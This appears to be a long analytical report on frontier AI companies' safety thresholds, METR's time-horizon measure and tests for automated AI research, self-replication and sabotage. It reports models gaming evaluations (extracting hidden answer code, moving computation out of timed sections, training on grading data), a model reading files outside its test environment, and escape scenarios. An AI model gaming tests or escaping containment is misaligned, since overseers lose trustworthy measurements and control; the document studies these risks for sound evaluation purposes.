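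Such a rule is attractive because it binds the company before anyone knows which product it will delay. Employees and outsiders can check whether the company kept to it. It also gets work done early, since engineers who know that a model due next year will need better security have a reason to start now. Anthropic counts this "forcing function" among the past successes of its policy.

The objection is that the thresholds turned out to be unclear just when they began to matter. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already decided to write sabotage risk reports for its strongest models whether or not they crossed the threshold. Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks after making the Opus 4.6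 judgment.

The rewritten policy still has thresholds, but they now require a strong argument that the risk is under control instead of a fixed list of safeguards. Anthropic found such lists "overly rigid" for future models, and it does not think anyone can specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. An argument can take account of new evidence and new kinds of safeguards. The drawback, Anthropic admits, is that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

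Anthropic also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For automated research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not cause catastrophe by using or stealing a model. This would probably require security around the fourth of the five levels defined by the research institute RAND, and would also require controls on the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to attempt ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and become better than outside bug hunters at breaking its own safeguards. The company could do all of this and still not meet the standard it recommends, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

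OpenAI kept its fixed thresholds, but one proved hard to apply. After one of the company's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, experts disagreed about whether the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that if the attack did not reach that level, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the model might have to find a more severe kind of flaw to qualify, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system. Further details of the attack would not necessarily have resolved the dispute, because it was about what the threshold's wording meant.

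The right response at that level was also uncertain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post about the 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Until it does, the framework calls for halting development. On 7 August OpenAI determined that its Astra model "may have" critical cyber capabilities. It paused many of the jobs that used the model but allowed some Astra training and testing to continue in more secure environments. Whether this followed the framework depends on whether a model that may be Critical should be treated as Critical. Under Anthropic's old default, a model was treated as having crossed a threshold if there was doubt about whether it had, and any company that writes a fixed threshold would do well to copy that.

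Reasoned cases have also been criticized. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February 2026 argument and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Failing to make the case would have triggered stricter safeguards under an if-then rule, but under the new policy the company largely decides what happens after a bad review.

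*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI, rated twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or defined the capabilities at which it would pause development.

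These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The method also favors one side of the dispute, because it rewards numerical limits that Anthropic, for one, doubts anyone can yet set well. The 52% figure is harder to dismiss, because it shows that much of the shortfall came from practices that at least one competitor had already put in writing.

The Code partly settles the choice between the two approaches for its signatories, who need both measurable tiers for loss of control and cyberattacks and a reasoned justification for accepting the risk. The sensible way to combine them is to set a threshold at which the company must present its justification, and to fix in advance a rule for what happens if that justification fails.

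### Arguments from marginal risk

A company may also argue that its model's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds, is small because other companies' models already pose the same danger. Under a footnote in Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate. OpenAI adopted a similar allowance that spring. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might now release even a model that presented "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

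The current policy allows more use of the marginal risk argument but adds more procedural requirements. If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk while the industry's overall risk is high, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, approval is required from both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission.

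Deciding whether to pause is a collective action problem. If a careful company stops and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic has therefore made some promises that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. These conditions are narrow, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether they hold.

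The argument is strongest for misuse scenarios. If a criminal can get the same help from five companies' models, withdrawing one of them changes little. But each company can truthfully make this point, so all five models stay on the market even if withdrawing them together would remove the danger.

For loss of control it is much weaker, because one company's escaped model does not take the place of another's. If five companies each ran an independent 1% risk of losing control of a model in a given year, the chance of at least one such event would be

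1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

A sixth company with the same risk would raise the combined risk to about 5.9%, so it would add nearly its full 1%. The company could still argue that its research or example makes the others safer, but it would need evidence of that influence.

Companies can also act without waiting for their rivals. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. A common threshold would remove much of the need for marginal arguments, since no company would fall behind its competitors by respecting it.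 Until there is one, signatories of the Code have less freedom than the company policies suggest, because Commitment 4 bases acceptability only on the risks from the provider's own model, with no allowance for what competitors have released.

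## Measuring how long a task a model can complete alone

A threshold such as "software tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours" is useful only if someone can measure how close a model is to it. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. If a model's 50% horizon is two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

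The number measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as the time an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. Repetition doesn't make a task longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that lists its estimates, treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

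### How the method works

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the measure because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to translate into real work and new benchmarks soon become too easy. They started with 170 tasks, nearly all from three collections:

- 66 single steps of software work that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files.
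- 97 tasks from a collection called HCAST, which take from one minute to 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the agent has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and then write a program that does it.
- Seven machine-learning research problems from a collection called RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours.

A program scores every task automatically.

METR then timed people on the tasks. It paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the longer ones, with bonuses for success and speed, and its own staff did the shortest. The paper draws on more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours rather than two and a half. For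 21 tasks, researchers had to estimate the time.

METR then puts the model in a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the agent on each task in the main set. It ran each task eight times in 2025 and now runs each six times. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. If a task is scored on a sliding scale, METR bases the pass mark on human performance.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

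p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

In this formula, p is the predicted probability that the model completes a task, and t is the time the task takes a skilled person. The model's 50% horizon is h, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are base 2, so each doubling of the task length counts as one step. For each model, METR finds the values of h and b that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is one half.

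Suppose that h is 16 hours and b is 0.7. To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8. The exponential term must then equal 0.25, so

0.7 × (log₂ 16 − log₂ t) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

Dividing by 0.7 gives 1.98, so the 80% horizon is almost two doublings shorter than the 50% horizon:

t = 16 / 2^1.98 ≈ 4 hours.

The same curve predicts 94% success on one-hour tasks and 20% on 64-hour tasks. With a flatter slope of 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be 16 hours, but the 80% horizon would fall to about 2.3 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real models were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

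To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeats the calculation on thousands of random resamples of the tasks and runs. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

### How fast horizons have grown

Kwa and colleagues estimate a time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025. Over the whole period, the time horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

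In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored or timed. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time was about 196 days, the same as METR's latest figure from the old suite. But the estimate fell from 165 days to 131 (interval 107 to 161) for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024.

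Some of that acceleration came from the new mix of tasks. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper. The table shows METR's January estimates and its corrected March figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
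| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The Code requires a provider to estimate when its models will reach the next tier, and that estimate depends on which doubling time the provider uses. Suppose its best model has a 12-hour horizon and the next tier begins at 40 hours, which is 1.7 doublings away. The provider has about a year if the horizon doubles every 207 days, seven and a half months if it doubles every 131 days, and five months if it doubles every 89 days.

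### Where the measurements become unreliable

The tasks in version 1.1 are now too easy to measure the strongest models well. None takes longer than 30 hours. METR has human times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and the other 26 ratings are estimates.

METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 14.5 hours alone, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours. In March 2026 it found that a term in its software had made every fitted curve slightly too flat, which inflated the results of strong models. The corrected estimate is 11 hours 59 minutes (METR, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and doesn't take the specific number literally.

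When a model passes nearly every task, there are few failures to show where the fitted curve should fall for long tasks, so results on very short tasks can have a disproportionate effect on the estimate. METR demonstrated this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its estimated 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, because removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the whole fitted curve steeper.

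Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. For an assessor, the upper end of the interval matters more than the central estimate. A provider could not use the Opus 4.6 result to show that the model was below a 40-hour tier, because 40 hours is well inside the interval even without a safety margin. METR could not set an upper limit for Mythos 5.

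### How cheating changes the estimate

METR normally counts a run as a failure if the agent exploited a bug in the test or used a forbidden method. When only a few long tasks are informative, this choice can affect the result more than anything else in the analysis. METR (2026) faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

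Counting those runs as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range the suite can measure. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

An assessor who needs an upper bound can't safely use the lowest figure, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. Fixing the loophole and running the task again would be better. The exploit is also worth recording separately, since breaking out of a test's limits takes some of the same skills as the hacking steps in an escape scenario.

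### Criticisms and METR's replies

One complaint is that a few tasks can decide the result. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had just 14 tasks. METR also found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed the model's strong results on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR agrees that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, but says its published intervals already allow for this.

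Critics have also questioned the human times. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objected that METR had relied on an extremely small and biased sample of its peers. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reported that METR's data put the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. METR's own analysis suggests that errors of that size are not rare, since about one in five of its researchers' estimates differ from a task's true length by more than a factor of four.

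These errors push the results in both directions. The tasks with the longest ratings are probably shorter than their ratings on average, since extreme values in noisy data are often extreme partly by chance. METR thinks that correcting for this could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%. But METR also ignores failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including the failures would raise horizons by 28–47%.

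The doubling time changes much less, by under 10% in every version of that analysis. If METR rates every task at half its true length, every model's horizon is halved but the rate of growth stays the same. An error that grew with task length could still distort the trend. Such an error would arise if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

A more serious objection is that the tasks are self-contained, a program can score them, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks, but improved on them at a similar rate to less messy ones.

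The people METR timed were also new to the material. When METR gave contractors real problems from one of its own code repositories, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A two-hour horizon may therefore correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of work by someone who knows the code, which helps explain why a model can do well on METR's suite and still disappoint an employer.

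Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with company figures for real research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If the companies' time estimates assume someone who already knows the project, that could explain much of the gap, though probably not all of it. The comparison is also limited because METR's horizons were extrapolated rather than measured. Even so, it is a good reason not to use a horizon on clean tasks to forecast what an agent will do in a company.

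Other critics question the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each additional minute of human working time. The probability of success on a task of length t is then p = 2^(−t/h), where h is the added length that halves the success rate. If h is 16 hours, the 80% horizon is about 5 hours, close to the logistic curve's 4. On 64-hour tasks, the model predicts 6% success instead of the logistic curve's 20%. The suite has no tasks that long, so it can't be used to test which prediction is right.

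In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in earlier models' horizons may reflect how little difficulty rose over this range rather than faster progress.

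METR tried fitting a range of other curves to Opus 4.6's results. Most lowered the model's 50% horizon, by up to about a third, and many raised its 80% horizon, in some cases doubling it. By contrast, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* concluded that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. That analysis allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, which METR had not yet modelled when it tested the other curves. Because these estimates differ so much, an assessor should not base a decision on an 80% horizon.

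The same reanalysis found that steady exponential growth and accelerating growth fit the existing data equally well. A provider forecasting when its models will reach a tier should therefore give a range of dates that allows for both.

METR (2026) accepts many of these criticisms in a note on the method's limitations. One of the paper's main authors wrote the note and had "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The note defends the long-run trend as the paper's main result and gives much less weight to any single model's score. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but an assessor usually has to decide about one model.

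### What a horizon can show about risk

A short horizon is fairly good evidence that a model can't carry out a long technical operation alone, provided the testers brought out its full ability. Anthropic's old checkpoint for replication relied on the same reasoning. A long horizon removes that evidence, but it doesn't show that the model could complete any particular harmful plan.

The length of task a model can complete alone varies greatly with the kind of work. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, and found horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A model trying to copy itself might write excellent installation scripts and then get stuck on a hosting company's sign-up page. An assessor who relied on that weakness would have to measure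 it again for each new model.

The 50% horizon can also overstate or understate the danger, depending on whether an agent can retry. Secret sabotage may require an agent to get everything right the first time, in which case the horizon overstates the danger. A hacker who can try again without being caught needs only one success. On the invented curve above, an agent has a 20% chance of completing a 64-hour task in one attempt, but a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

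However, real attempts are not independent. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only on the tasks with mixed results. An assessor should therefore look at results task by task, especially for tasks that resemble a step in a risk scenario.

The method cannot measure time horizons at very high reliability. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

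A horizon also contains no information about a model's propensities or the affordances it will have in use.

### Extending and replacing the measure

Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but timing people on them takes a lot of human work. Having three people attempt each of ten 200-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours, more than twice the total human work behind the 2025 paper.

METR's November 2026 update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Kinniment and colleagues also calculate a separate capability index and check how robust their results are. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

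The update also covers work that is harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for the automated-research scenario because a research team has to choose which questions are worth asking as well as run the experiments.

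Another approach is to set very large projects whose results a computer can still check. In MirrorCode, which METR built with Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR found that agents could complete versions that would take people weeks. METR also set eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack its infrastructure. Agents did much worse when a challenge required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent, which are the skills a model would need to survive a company's efforts to shut it down.

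For some recent models, METR has relied on several kinds of evidence instead of a time horizon. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 using scores on 212 benchmarks from Anthropic, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It also ran a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. This combination can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in a single number, but much of the evidence comes from the company under assessment, and it is harder to compare between models.

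METR is also trying to measure how much a model speeds up a person's work. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This method doesn't require knowing how long the task takes a person without AI, and it works even when neither model could do the task alone. METR has so far tried it on only one task, where timing the program is enough to check the result, so the gain may be smaller in research where success is harder to recognise.

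## Testing for automated AI research, self-replication and sabotage

A time horizon measures ability on software tasks in general. For the most serious scenarios, providers need more direct tests of whether a model could do AI research without people, copy itself to other machines, or damage the work of the company that runs it.

### Research tasks with human baselines

Until 2026, much of Anthropic's evidence that its models could not automate AI research came from research tasks on which they fell short. A program scores each task, and Anthropic matches certain scores to an amount of skilled human work. In one task, the model must speed up a piece of low-level code called a kernel. Making it 4 times faster counts as one hour of a person's work, 200 times faster as eight hours, and 300 times faster as 40 hours. Anthropic reasoned that a model that could not do a week of well-defined research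 could hardly replace a research team.

That reasoning no longer works, because the models now pass. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, gives these results with the standard scaffold:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Highest mark set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel | 190× | 399× | 300× (40 hours) |
| Forecast a time series (lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | below 5.3 (40 hours) |
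| Speed up the training of a language model | 34× | 52× | 4× (4 to 8 hours) |
| Train a controller for a four-legged robot | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 (4 hours) |
| Write a compiler (complex tests passed) | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% (40 hours) |

Mythos Preview reached the mark on every task in the suite except the compiler. Anthropic concluded that the suite could no longer show that a model was below the threshold, and it did not use these results in its decision.

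The kernel task also gives reason to doubt the earlier reassurance, because the result depended heavily on the scaffold. Opus 4.6 reached 190× with the standard scaffold, just under the eight-hour mark, and 427× with an experimental one, well above the 40-hour mark. An assessor who had tried only the standard scaffold would have put the model's ability at less than a day's work instead of more than a week's.

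High scores also need checking. Mythos Preview cheated on these tasks in two ways that Anthropic had not seen on them before. In one task it moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, and in another it trained its forecasting model on the data meant for grading it. Anthropic excluded the affected runs, and people checked the best of the remaining ones.

Outside testers set the harder problem of rediscovering five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project. Mythos Preview found four and Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to think of, test and implement those four. The model had little time to run experiments and might have done better with more. But it drew overconfident conclusions and misjudged the quality of its own ideas, and the problem gave quicker, clearer feedback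 than most research does.

### What staff report

In April Anthropic also surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so this time. Such discussions can clear up misunderstandings, but a company that has them only with people who gave worrying answers will tend to end up with fewer worrying answers.

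The sample is also too small to support firm conclusions. Even if Anthropic had picked the 18 at random, one "yes" would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from almost none to about 27% of staff. METR (2026) objected to the sample size, coarse questions and question framing of the survey behind Anthropic's February risk report, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, because other evidence, including METR's own tests, supported that conclusion.

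Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with having no AI help. Their answers varied widely, with an average of roughly fourfold. Anthropic estimated that a gain of this size would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, and that reaching a factor of two would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.

A rough calculation shows how strong that claim is. Suppose progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' output. If a 40-fold uplift is needed to double the pace, the exponent is

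ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19,

and a fourfold uplift raises the pace by a factor of only

4^0.19 ≈ 1.3.

Anthropic cites the computing power needed for experiments as a limit, but this limit would matter less if models became better than people at choosing which experiments to run.

### Shares of real research work

Companies can also measure the share of their own research tasks that agents complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, takes this approach. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

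*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents' success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded on 79% of jobs checking on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding jobs for inference (running finished models).

This evidence comes from real work, so it avoids the artificiality of a test suite. But researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI acknowledged that the mix of tasks had changed. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 80% on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones. If easy tasks grow from 5% to 43% of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%. Better delegation could therefore double the success rate without any improvement in the models. It probably doesn't explain the whole rise, but an assessor should ask for results on a fixed set of task types.

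When OpenAI interviewed its researchers, they complained about the agents' research judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, though the choice was hypothetical.

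Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier, The Rundown AI reports. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The index behind the estimate weights tasks by how long they take people and relies partly on ratings by Claude itself. The estimate can't be compared with OpenAI's figure, because it is a share of the company's work, while OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks that staff had already decided to hand over.

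### Trends in overall capability

If AI were speeding up AI research, new models should be improving faster than before. Anthropic checks for this by combining results from hundreds of benchmarks and about 300 models into one score per model. It uses a method from exam design that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. Anthropic then fits one straight line to the scores of its earlier leading models and another to those of its later ones. It divides the later slope by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast as before.

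With Mythos Preview included, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the second line started. The model's score was also uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it precisely.

A steeper trend line does not show what caused the acceleration, and Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its pace of progress. First, it interviewed the people behind the main advances and concluded that they had made them without significant help from AI. Second, any AI help would have come from earlier, weaker models, so it would be weak evidence about Mythos Preview. Third, the productivity gains from AI were too small to double the pace. Fourth, when Anthropic followed up early claims that the model had made a major research contribution alone, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or were the reliable execution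 of a person's plan. The interviews are the most direct evidence, but readers cannot check them because Anthropic kept the details of the research confidential.

By the autumn, AI looked like a much larger part of the explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks in which a small team studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

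METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. Taken at face value, that means AI alone raised the pace to about

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times the old rate. The estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also had little evidence about research without clear answers. But it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

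### Whether models have crossed the research thresholds

Anthropic judged in April that Mythos Preview had not crossed its automated-research threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. It based this judgment mainly on the experience of staff who had used the model heavily in their daily work, where it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones.

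To make this judgement easier to follow, Anthropic published some of the model's failures. In one, a user caught four errors in a technical tutorial the model had written, and kept finding more after asking twice for a fact-check. In another, the model was supposed to speed up some code, but it ran about 160 further experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a good measurement by chance.

Anthropic says its judgements have become more subjective because its models pass most objectively scored tests. Trends in capability are noisy and describe the past, and staff opinions may be unreliable. The remaining weaknesses, such as poor judgement about what to check, are also hard to test for. If someone can define a task precisely and score it automatically, a current model can probably do it well.

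Later assessments reached similar conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, in June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, in September, both judged the model to be well below the company's human engineers and its progress to be in line with existing trends. In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, rejected that decision, noting that METR had published its estimate of 1.9 only days before.

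METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic was also less certain in private than in public. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two in the public version of its August risk report. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

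With a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, nobody can show that the pace is below double, so the cautious course is to treat the threshold as crossed. Anthropic's older policy would have required this, and the company did so in its November filing to investors.

OpenAI's thresholds need different evidence. OpenAI sets its High level at the performance of a strong mid-career engineer. An agent that fails at three-quarters of complex inference coding tasks does not meet that standard for inference coding, but it might for checking training runs. The threshold's wording does not specify how to average across the two jobs. The Critical level, which requires either a fivefold speed-up or a superhuman research agent, looks further off on these figures.

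### Self-replication

A model that escaped its developer's control would have to obtain money, computing power and its own weights, then install a copy that keeps running. Evaluators test these abilities separately, in simulations or isolated environments, because a successful full trial could create the danger they want to rule out. Separate tests also show which step is hardest for the model.

The UK government's AI Security Institute published the most detailed early set of such tests, *RepliBench*, in April 2025. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. The institute tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of the components and were improving quickly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families; on the hardest variants, it did so for 9. Models could rent cloud servers and copy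 weights that had simple protection, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running reliably.

These scores count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. On a single task with independent attempts, a model reaches 50% by this measure if each attempt succeeds only 6.7% of the time, because

1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5.

Ten attempts are a fair allowance for steps that a model could retry unnoticed, but too many for a step such as an identity check, where repeated failures would attract attention. A single missing ability can prevent replication, so success on 15 of the 20 task families does not mean that a model is three-quarters of the way to replicating.

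Models have since become much better at the hacking that an escape might require. In April 2026, outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours, which no other leading model had done. The simulated network had no active defenders and little monitoring. The model could also break out of test environments with known weaknesses, but found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date one. It failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems. The testers regarded all these results as lower bounds, because the model's performance was still improving as they let it generate more text.

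In September, Anthropic reported that an external partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside the environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

A weakly protected network is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to obtaining weights. The results are much weaker evidence about whether a copy could earn money and survive for months while people tried to shut it down. That is harder to simulate because it depends on how hosting companies, banks and investigators respond. An assessor who relies on a model's failure at this stage needs recent tests of it, because a 2025 result may no longer hold.

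### Sabotage

To sabotage its developer, a model would need both the ability to pursue a hidden aim and a tendency to do so unprompted. Providers test for the two separately.

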